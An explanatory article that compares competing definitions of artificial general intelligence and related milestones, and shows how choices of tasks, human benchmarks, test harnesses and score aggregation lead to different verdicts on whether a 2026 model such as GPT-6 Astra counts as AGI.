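# How definitions of advanced AI shape disagreement about AI risk

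## The main terms for advanced AI and what their definitions measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Writers on AI risk also use the terms superintelligence, transformative AI, high-level machine intelligence and "powerful AI". Each term names a milestone, a level of AI capability or impact that people forecast, claim to have reached or tie decisions to. People disagree about the exact test for almost all of these milestones, so two people arguing about when AGI will arrive or how dangerous it will be may mean different kinds of AI.

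In September 2026, after OpenAI had released its model Astra and suggested that AGI had arrived or was close, Musser's Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reported what several researchers mean by the term. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates AGI to the first large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots: "We got AGI when we started to have language." He argues that a model has to learn a great deal about the world to predict the next word of any text, and that people can then ask it an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness says today's systems do not qualify. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better.

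Agüera y Arcas judges models by how many kinds of task they can take on, while Bach judges them by how much text and computing power they need. Nothing in these remarks suggests that the two men disagree about what the models can do.

### Where the terms come from

The earliest known definition of AGI appears in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. It covers AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Gubrud added that such a machine need not be conscious or copy the brain, as long as it could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft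 or planning a battle. He feared an arms industry that could run without people, and his definition covers the machines that would make one possible.

The phrase did not catch on until Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, was looking for a book title. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a volume on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". He knew this title would annoy people because narrow AI is also real AI, as he conceded in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He therefore emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned only afterwards that Gubrud had already used the term. He also acknowledged that the name is imperfect, because no real system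 will ever be totally general and nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is.

Goertzel's own definition describes something closer to a mind than the replacement worker in Gubrud's. The newsletter essay *agi (disambiguation)* quotes him as defining AGI, loosely, as systems with a reasonable degree of "self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied complex problems and can learn to handle kinds of problem that were unknown to them when they were built.

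Legg, meanwhile, was working with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on the word "intelligence". They gathered some seventy existing definitions, many of them in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), and boiled them down to one sentence, which appears in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

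Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could generate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, capped to keep it finite. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simpler environments get more weight, and an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth as much. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, has the highest possible score. Since no procedure can calculate K in general, nobody can use the formula to grade a real system directly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) treats this as the formula's main drawback.

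The formula makes no reference to humans, so it produces a score without classifying any system as "human level". It also ignores the resources a system uses. Legg and Hutter considered adding limits on time and computing resources, but rejected the idea in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) as "either superfluous, or wrong". Bach complains that models consume vast amounts of internet data, but their measure would count this waste only if it lowered the reward.

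Most people in the industry now quote an economic definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson had earlier proposed an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. His test gives a percentage, whereas OpenAI's definition sets a threshold at "most". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, notes that OpenAI's wording does not specify which tasks qualify or how many make up "most".

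Researchers who survey AI experts have mostly avoided "AGI" and asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they have defined in two different ways. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined it for their survey as machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Katja Grace and colleagues, in their later surveys, reserved the term for machines that need no human help and beat workers on both quality and cost, whatever the task. This is a much higher bar, since machines must outperform workers at every task, and at lower cost, rather than match a typical human in most professions. The same surveys ask separately about full automation of labor, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Even specialists confuse the two definitions of HLMI. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of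 their text and then checked it, describe HLMI in their summary as outperforming humans at every task, but in a later chapter they attribute Müller and Bostrom's weaker definition to the survey by Grace and colleagues.

Bostrom also gave the standard definition of superintelligence. His 2014 book of that name applies the word to any intellect that can "greatly exceed the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He treats HLMI as a stage on the way to superintelligence.

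Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted a term for the AI that would matter most to society, however it worked internally. In 2016 he defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change in society at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He deliberately included systems that lack many human abilities. Forecasters often quantify his definition, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Because people had begun to use "transformative" for changes of very different sizes, Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone proposed three grades: narrowly transformative AI, which irreversibly changes one sector, such as warfare or education; transformative AI, which changes most of society, as electricity did; and radically transformative AI, which matches Karnofsky's definition because it causes change on the scale of the agricultural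 or industrial revolution.

"Powerful AI", the newest of the main terms, comes from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, prefers it to "AGI", which he finds too "religious" and "sci-fi", as *agi (disambiguation)* reports. He defines it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do on a computer whatever a remote worker can do, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. The system has no body, though it can direct robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and its owners can run millions of copies at once.

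### The choices inside a definition

Anyone who defines a milestone for advanced AI makes several choices, often without noticing. The most basic is whether to measure what the system can do or how it affects the world. Most of the definitions above describe an ability. Karnofsky's describes an effect, and so do some of the cruder tests that businesspeople have proposed. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from a non-profit that tests AI models, lists two of them, $100 billion in profits and 10% annual growth in the world economy. A machine could have every ability on Gubrud's list and change nothing because its owners keep it in a laboratory, and a system with large gaps in its abilities might still transform an economy if it is good at the tasks that had held growth back.

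Definitions also differ in the range of tasks they cover. "Most economically valuable work" can be measured by jobs or by wages, and the results can differ. Suppose, with invented figures, that office work makes up 40 percent of all jobs and 55 percent of all wages. A machine that took over all office work and nothing else would do most economically valuable work measured by wages, but not by jobs. Whether a definition includes physical work makes the largest difference. The HLMI of Grace and colleagues covers every task, including physical ones such as plumbing. METR limits its definition to non-physical work and defines AGI as AI that automates the vast majority of such work "at an expert level, including complex, months-long projects". The last phrase adds the length of a task, which most other definitions leave out. A system may do each hour of an engineer's work well and still be unable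 to carry out a project that takes months.

Definitions of "human level" also differ in which humans they use for comparison. Müller and Bostrom chose a typical human. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whose definition Sarma and colleagues describe, chose a well-educated adult, and a definition common among forecasters requires matching the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Researchers at Google DeepMind instead defined a series of levels. The lowest for a general system is the performance of an unskilled person, and the highest is outperforming every skilled human. OpenAI's charter refers only to "humans". The gap between a typical person and the best specialist is small in some jobs and enormous in others, such as mathematics, so this choice alone can greatly change how capable a system must be to qualify.

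Almost no definitions of advanced AI state how often the system may fail. "Outperform" might refer to average quality, or it might require that the machine never make a mistake a competent worker would not make. A translation system could write better prose than most professionals but invent a clause in one contract out of fifty. It would beat them on average, but no law firm would let it work alone. Reliability matters here because the abilities of current AI are what Sarma and colleagues call jagged, exceptional in some areas and weak in others. A definition that includes "every task" implicitly requires reliability, since a machine that often botches a task cannot be better at it than the people who do it now. Definitions that require only "most" tasks allow a system to fail often at the rest.

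Definitions also differ in which stage of AI's development they refer to. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a system with the capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it; people put it to use in products and workflows; and measurable effects on society begin. HLMI and full automation of labor concern what machines could do, so they belong to the first stage, while transformative AI belongs to the last. The delays between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the delay with electricity may be a poor guide to AI.

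Finally, a definition can measure the skills a system already has or its ability to gain new ones. Agüera y Arcas and Bach disagree about which to measure. The AI researcher François Chollet is the best-known defender of measuring learning. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", which takes into account what the system knew beforehand and how much experience it needed. He considers ordinary tasks a poor test because a system can master them by memorising. Peter Voss, in a definition that Legg and Hutter included in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, likewise spoke of "the ability to learn anything". Economic definitions don't take into account how a system acquired its skills, since an employer who needs accounts done has no reason to mind how many ledgers it trained on.

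The table compares the terms by these choices. It has no column for reliability because none of the definitions gives an acceptable failure rate.

| Term | Ability or effect | Tasks, and physical work | Human comparison | Possible or in use | Skill or learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud's AGI | Ability | Any industrial or military operation that needs human intelligence | The human brain | Possible | Both |
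| Goertzel's AGI | Ability | Varied complex problems; physical work not mentioned | None | Possible | Mostly learning |
| Legg and Hutter's intelligence | Ability | All computable environments | None | Possible | Reward earned, however the agent earns it |
| OpenAI's AGI | Ability | Most economically valuable work; physical work not excluded | "Humans" | Not stated | Skill |
| METR's AGI | Ability | Vast majority of non-physical work | Experts | Not stated | Skill |
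| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Ability | Most professions, physical ones included | A typical human | Possible | Skill |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Ability and cost | Every task, physical ones included | Human workers | Possible | Skill |
| Full automation of labor | Ability and cost | Every occupation | Human workers | Possible | Skill |
| Superintelligence | Ability | Virtually all domains; cognitive performance | Humans, by a wide margin | Possible | Skill |
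| Transformative AI | Effect | None specified | None | In use | Neither |
| "Powerful AI" | Ability | Most intellectual fields; no body | Nobel Prize winners | Possible | Skill |

### One system against the definitions

A system might do better work than most office workers but be unable to handle physical objects and occasionally fail at simple tasks, such as copying a date from one form to another.

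The system clearly does not meet Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI or the definition of full automation of labor, because a single task it cannot do is enough to rule out both. It is not a superintelligence either, because outperforming most office workers is far from greatly exceeding humans in virtually everything. Its lack of hands would not disqualify it as "powerful AI", but it would fail that definition's comparison with Nobel Prize winners. It does seem to reach the second of DeepMind's levels, "competent" AGI, which requires a system to outperform half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. According to *agi (disambiguation)*, the DeepMind researchers thought this level came closest to what most people mean by AGI.

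It is unclear whether the system meets OpenAI's definition. The answer depends on whether one counts work by jobs, hours or wages, and on whether a system is "highly autonomous" if a clerk has to check its dates. Müller and Bostrom's HLMI raises a similar counting problem. The system can't work as a nurse, an electrician or a cook, so the result depends on how finely one divides office work into professions. METR's definition requires facts that the description leaves out, such as whether the system works at an expert's level and can see a project through for months. The description also leaves out whether the system can learn a job that nobody had trained it for, which Goertzel and Chollet would want to observe.

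Whether the system is transformative AI depends on its effect on the economy. It qualifies if companies adopt it widely and economic growth rises sharply, but not if they use it mainly to write and summarise emails. Laboratory tests of its abilities could not distinguish these two cases. Legg and Hutter's measure assigns the system a number, but nobody can calculate it.

### From research papers to company announcements

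In the 1990s, the researchers who later adopted the term AGI were a fringe group. Goertzel told Musser that if you talked about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase". They wanted a name for ambitious work and did not aim to stop at the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point".

Companies then made AGI a goal and invested in it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) recounts that in January 2023 Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI that had AGI among its aims. It also quotes the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, which by 2024 was calling AGI "purely a marketing term, disconnected from the research sphere". That claim goes too far as history, since researchers chose the name and still design tests for AGI, but it is fairer as a description of how loosely companies have come to use the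 term.

OpenAI is the best-documented case. Besides the definition in its charter, the company used a vaguer one in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, which describes AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later described AGI as "a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". This wording leaves out the charter's requirements of autonomy and superior performance, and replaces "most" work with "many fields". In April 2026, Altman (2026) used the abbreviation twice in *Our principles* without defining it, although the charter and its definition were still on the company's website that June. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points to the tension between Altman publicly questioning whether the term is useful and his company still raising capital on the promise of building AGI.

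Popular usage has meanwhile moved in the opposite direction. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who talk about AGI now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious, a property that Gubrud had expressly excluded. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a text on the website of the US Marine Corps University, contains the phrase "Superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI)", followed by a definition very close to Bostrom's. "AGI" may therefore mean something modest in a company's announcement and a machine beyond all human ability in a military scenario.

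In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, an essay in the journal Science, the computer scientist Mitchell (2024) warned that large companies and governments were already making important decisions based on what they thought AGI would entail, while the AI community was still arguing about whether the term means anything coherent. She traced part of the trouble to the fact that many AI practitioners view intelligence very differently from the scientists who study it in humans and other animals, a difference that rewording the definition will not fix.

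## Why the same AI system passes one definition of AGI and fails another

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had made a similar claim in the spring, posted "AGI has arrived." Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of such claims, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a commentary by the consultancy Forrester. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that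 an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

These people were talking about the same model, and many of its test results were public. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. A verdict depends on all three, because the definition states what AGI is, the test turns that definition into tasks, and the standard of evidence determines which results are good enough.

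Two examiners can agree about what an AI system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, if they test different abilities or combine the scores differently. Suppose both define AGI as matching a well-educated adult, and the system scores 95 out of 100 on university exams and 10 out of 100 on remembering what it learned last week. If they count only the exams, the system easily passes. If they also count memory and require an average of 50, it still passes, with 52.5. If they require at least 50 on each, it fails.

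### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

The AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's time, while conceding that no test for AGI is generally accepted. Astra's results vary so widely that people who quote only the highest or only the lowest score will seem to be describing different models. OpenAI reports 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. On two other tests, Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench, the figures are 59.3% and 41.4%.

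Some of the evidence comes from systems other than Astra. Turing's Imitation Game requires a machine to converse as a human would, and the Lovelace Test requires it to originate something its designers cannot explain from its design. For both tests, the Society's table relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced that proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The Society warns against crediting one system with what another has done. Brockman's phrase "the AGI era" could cover everything OpenAI has built, but he also said that the creation of AGI "might be about this model", which refers to a single system.

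For one test in the comparison, Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten substantially different tasks and agreed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Under this rule, a system can fail any two tasks, however basic, and still pass, but completing only seven is not enough, however well it does them. Marcus referred to these tasks when he answered Huang.

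Brockman drew attention to ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without written instructions, so the system has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. The AGI Society reports two results for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model and the type of test were the same, but the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it receives from one move to the next, was different. ARC Prize obtained 62.7% with its standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests.

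There is a good case for each score. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between models from different companies. The adapter is closer to what a customer might get from a product OpenAI designed as a whole. A person playing the same games would remember their thinking from a minute earlier, so depriving the model of its earlier reasoning looks like a handicap. But someone who wants to know what the model can do by itself may not want to count the support around it. If the pass mark were 90%, this choice alone would determine whether the model passed. Brockman's post that the test was "now saturated" fits only the higher score.

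ARC Prize sets no pass mark for AGI. It called Astra "meaningful progress" towards generalisation but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. Walsh says this is because the test measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of human intelligence. The test is also narrower than the definition behind it. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, which is impressive if intelligence means acquiring skills efficiently, as Chollet holds. But this counts only moves inside the game, while Chollet's definition would also count the training Astra had beforehand.

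### Google DeepMind's levels

Some researchers have tried to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, classify systems by performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and by generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. They distinguish six levels of performance:

- Level 0 is no AI.
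- Level 1, "emerging", is at or slightly above the level of an unskilled person.
- Level 2, "competent", is at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, so the system does as well as the median skilled adult.
- Level 3, "expert", is at least the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, "virtuoso", is at least the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, "superhuman", is better than everyone.

Each level has a narrow and a general version. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the table, which lists the chess computer Deep Blue as a virtuoso narrow AI and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, as a superhuman narrow AI. A superhuman general system would be a superintelligence. Morris and colleagues judge a system only by what it can do, not how it does it. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they also want the tasks to have real value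 outside the laboratory, and they count physical abilities toward generality but don't require them.

Under this scheme, a chess program can be better than any human and still nowhere near AGI. The scheme also shows why two people can mean different things when they say that a system "is AGI". Morris and colleagues classed the language models of their time as "emerging AGI", a level below what they think most people mean by "AGI".

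The difficulty comes in assigning a level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the general version of Level 2 as performance at the 50th percentile "across most tasks". Take an invented system that reaches the following percentiles of skilled adults on ten tasks:

99, 99, 95, 92, 80, 70, 60, 40, 20, 5

Suppose an AI system is at or above the 50th percentile on seven tasks out of ten and at or above the 90th on four. To count as competent, it must reach the 50th percentile on "most" tasks, and to count as expert, it must reach the 90th on most. If "most" means more than half, the system is competent but not expert. If "most" means at least eight out of ten, it is only emerging, provided that it does as well as an unskilled person on enough of the tasks. Suppose someone then removes the three weakest tasks from the list, perhaps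 because they involve images and the examiner cares only about text. The system is at or above the 90th percentile on four of the remaining seven, so if "most" means more than half, it is now expert, even though its abilities haven't changed.

Morris and colleagues use several grades of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general. A system that has mastered a dozen related tasks doesn't usefully fit either, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five grades of generality instead. This describes such systems better but creates more boundaries to argue about.

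Google DeepMind's later paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. According to the paper, existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Anyone who assigns Astra a level therefore has to choose the tasks and estimate many of the percentiles themselves.

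### Ten domains and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists the tasks a system must perform to qualify. It requires the system to equal or surpass a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at each. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the theory and assigns ten points to each, and a system needs all hundred points to count as AGI.

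| Domain, out of 10 points | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each domain has parts that are scored separately. Long-term memory retrieval, for instance, offers up to six points for producing ideas and words fluently and up to four for not making things up. Both models earned four points for fluency and none for accuracy. GPT-5's scores are very uneven, with full marks in mathematics and none for long-term memory storage. A typical storage task is to summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user showed the system the day before.

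The "well-educated adult" definition of AGI deliberately excludes physical skills and economic value. A perfect score would not mean that a system could replace workers, and according to the paper, the score doesn't directly predict automation. The standard is also higher than the phrase suggests, because a perfect score requires mastery of every domain, which most people with a degree don't have.

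The profile depends on what counts as the system. A developer can compensate for missing long-term memory by putting huge amounts of text into each prompt, or for unreliable recall by attaching a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they mask weaknesses. ARC Prize's second score for Astra, however, includes the help of an adapter that carries reasoning forward. Someone who counts such help could reasonably give GPT-5 more than zero for memory. The scoring also needs human judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks but no automatic test, and they expect different graders to publish different totals.

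A person's score on a short memory test is evidence about their memory in general, because researchers have checked that the two are related. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that nobody has established whether human tests adapted for AI measure the same property in machines.

The website *A Definition of AGI* shows the same scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 as the paper it accompanies. Nobody seems to have published a total for Astra. GPT-5's 57% is therefore little guide to where AI stood in September 2026, though many people still quote it. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, treats the list of ten abilities as an advance on DeepMind's vaguer "wide range" of tasks. He also cites the 57% to suggest how far GPT-5 was from the human level, and that comparison depends heavily on how the scores are added up.

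### How much should the weakest domain count?

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean of the domain scores, so high scores in some domains can offset low scores in others. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for long-term memory storage. It would have a kind of amnesia that would not be visible in the total, so they recommend publishing the full profile of domain scores.

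Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to change the total itself. He uses the generalized mean, a formula with an adjustable exponent p. For scores s₁ to sₙ it is:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores, replaces it. At p = −1 the result is the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/s over all scores s. As p goes towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest single score.

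Compare an uneven system that scores 90, 90, 90 and 10 in four domains with an even one that scores 60 in all four.

| Rule | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, p = 1 | 70 | 60 |
| Geometric mean, p = 0 | 52 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean, p = −1 | 30 | 60 |
| Lowest score, p → −∞ | 10 | 60 |

The uneven system ranks ahead under the ordinary average and behind under every other rule in the table. With a pass mark of 50, it would pass under the first two rules and fail under the others.

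Fourati applies this to the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues. He reports an arithmetic mean of 58 for GPT-5 (their paper now gives 57), a geometric mean of 16 and a harmonic mean of 0. To get a single figure, he averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4.

GPT-5's drop from 58 to 16 depends heavily on how the formula treats zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with one millionth, which he describes as a possible noise floor. His formula uses scores from 0 to 100, and on that scale a floor of one millionth gives GPT-5's current profile a geometric mean of about 10. A floor of 0.0001, which is a millionth of the full scale, gives about 15, close to his published figure. A floor of one point gives 39. No measurement of GPT-5 supports one of these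 floors over the others.

Almost all of the drop in GPT-5's score comes from one domain, long-term memory storage. Its other nine scores have an arithmetic mean of 63, a geometric mean of 58 and a harmonic mean of 53. Fourati attributes both models' low results to minimal proficiency in several domains. That is right for GPT-4, which has four zeros, but GPT-5 has only one. He also considers a hypothetical future model that matches GPT-5 except for a 30% score in memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would rise only from 57 to 60, while its geometric mean would rise from about 15 to 54.

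Fourati supports his measure by noting that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, and that these results are closer to 24, the model's score on his measure, than to 58. This is weak evidence because the share of puzzles a model solves and its overall similarity to an educated adult are different quantities, so there is no reason to expect the two numbers to match.

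His underlying point is still sensible. Many jobs require several abilities at once, and a brilliant person who forgot every conversation overnight would be hard to employ. But how hard depends on the job, so no single value of p can be correct for every purpose. The choice of p also doesn't affect whether a system meets Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because a mean of 100 requires 100 in every domain, whatever the value of p. It does matter when people discuss how close a system is to meeting the definition, or when they set the pass mark below 100.

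### The exchange in Nature

In 2026, *Nature* published an essay by Chen and colleagues arguing that AI has already reached general intelligence, and later published a short reply. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand on the reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that the case that AGI has arrived rests largely on how well language models perform on tests, and that Chen and colleagues count success on the Turing Test as evidence.

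This kind of case is appealing partly because people judge one another's intelligence by what they say and do, without examining how their brains produce it. No person is good at everything either, so it seems unfair to disqualify a machine for a few odd weaknesses. If a system converses fluently, does well on exams across many fields and sometimes solves open mathematical problems, the burden of proof might seem to fall on those who deny that it has general intelligence.

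Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that this redefines the term. They argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that success on known tests is poor evidence of that. Companies train models on the tests themselves or on very similar material, so the models can do well on a test and badly in real settings that differ only modestly from it. Older programs such as the chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed versions of the Turing Test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges.

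They also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds could then do this with photographs they had never seen. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly. In a more recent experiment, people and language models judged how reliable news sources were, and often gave the same ratings. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give confident answers.

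The historical part of this reply is only partly right. "Flexible competence" fits Goertzel's use of the term AGI and the learning he wanted AGI to show. But Gubrud's earlier definition, which refers to industrial and military operations, was already close to the economic definitions that Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe as a later attempt to reframe AGI. They also appeal to Legg and Hutter, whose formula counts only the rewards an agent earns across environments. That formula supports their demand for breadth but not their argument that behaviour is insufficient.

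Their use of economic evidence is awkward too. They object to defining AGI by its economic usefulness, but cite small economic effects as evidence against it, including an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Small effects could mean that the systems are unreliable, as they suggest, or that companies are slow to change how they work. Some of the studies they cite on workplace tasks also date from 2023, long before Astra.

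The argument about unfamiliar situations is the most persuasive, because researchers can test it. They can change a question slightly, or give a model a task that could not have been in its training data, and see whether it still performs well. The results could change minds on either side. The argument about pigeons can't do this by itself, because someone who defines AGI by what a system does can accept all of it and still say that AGI has arrived.

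### Who moved the threshold?

Sceptics and companies accuse each other of changing the standard. The accusation against sceptics is older. In a 2004 book, the historian Pamela McCorduck described how people stop regarding the ability to solve a problem as evidence of intelligence once a machine has solved it. This became known as the AI effect, popularly summarised as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, critics said it relied on brute force.

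It can be fair to reject a test after a machine passes it. Many people had assumed that great chess required a broadly intelligent mind, and Deep Blue gave them good reason to drop that assumption because it could do nothing but play chess. A complaint of unfairness is justified when a critic says in advance that a particular result would be enough and then rejects it once a machine achieves it.

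Marcus has a good defence on the Turing Test. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an article he co-wrote in 2016 on the need to move beyond it, years before language models could hold a convincing conversation. Forrester's charge is more specific: Marcus helped write the 2025 definition with its ten domains, but answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage, several of which look to Forrester more like superintelligence. He does have two standards, and a system could meet one and not the other. But he did not invent the tasks in response to Astra, and nobody has shown that Astra meets the 2025 definition. The charge would be much stronger if Astra had scored 100 on the ten domains and Marcus had then switched to the ten tasks. As things stand, it is reasonable to ask him which standard would settle the matter for him.

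ARC Prize has repeatedly replaced its test with a harder one, which resembles the AI effect, but Chollet's definition of intelligence has stayed the same. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes how the second version followed systems that had beaten the first by using large amounts of computing power. ARC Prize announced the new version publicly and did not apply it to old results. The main drawback of replacing the test is that scores on different versions are not comparable. The best entry in the 2025 competition reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2, but the difference between that and Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 does not measure how much AI has improved.

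The opposite complaint is that companies lower the threshold so that they can announce success. OpenAI's charter still requires AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Brockman pointed to ARC-AGI-3 and to Astra's speed at filling in forms, working through spreadsheets and navigating websites. These results do not establish that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work, and he did not claim to have checked. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's definitions "expose serious flaws" in the claims about Astra. She objects that the definitions do not specify what counts as valuable work or which humans a system must beat.

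OpenAI did not rewrite its charter to fit Astra. Its president declared a new era without applying the charter's definition. Altman has called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", but his company's written threshold remains in place. Huang never stated a threshold, so there is no evidence that he lowered one. The complaint against the companies is a fair description of these announcements, but it is less convincing as a claim that all economic definitions are weak. A threshold of "most economically valuable work" may be harder to meet than a high score on any test that Astra has taken.

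### Agreeing on the rules first

One response is to settle how people should judge a claim before anyone examines the system. J. E. Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure for this in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. It rates a definition as low, partial or high on five questions:

- Can competent people turn it into a test and agree on the result?
- Does it require breadth, across areas that someone fixed in advance or on tasks new to the system?
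- Does it state whether the system must act autonomously?
- Does it specify whom or what the system must match?
- Does the rule keep the same meaning over time?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether anyone can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. Aguilera Briones does not combine the answers into a total, because a total would hide the disagreements he wants to expose.

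He tries the procedure on a claim he composed from common arguments, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can hold under a definition based on task performance if people accept the chosen tasks as broad enough. Under economic definitions, it remains undecided without evidence that AI is replacing workers on a large scale. On DeepMind's levels, the systems of the time rank as "emerging". The claim fails under the ten-domain definition because the systems have gaps in areas such as memory, and under Chollet's approach because they did badly on new puzzles.

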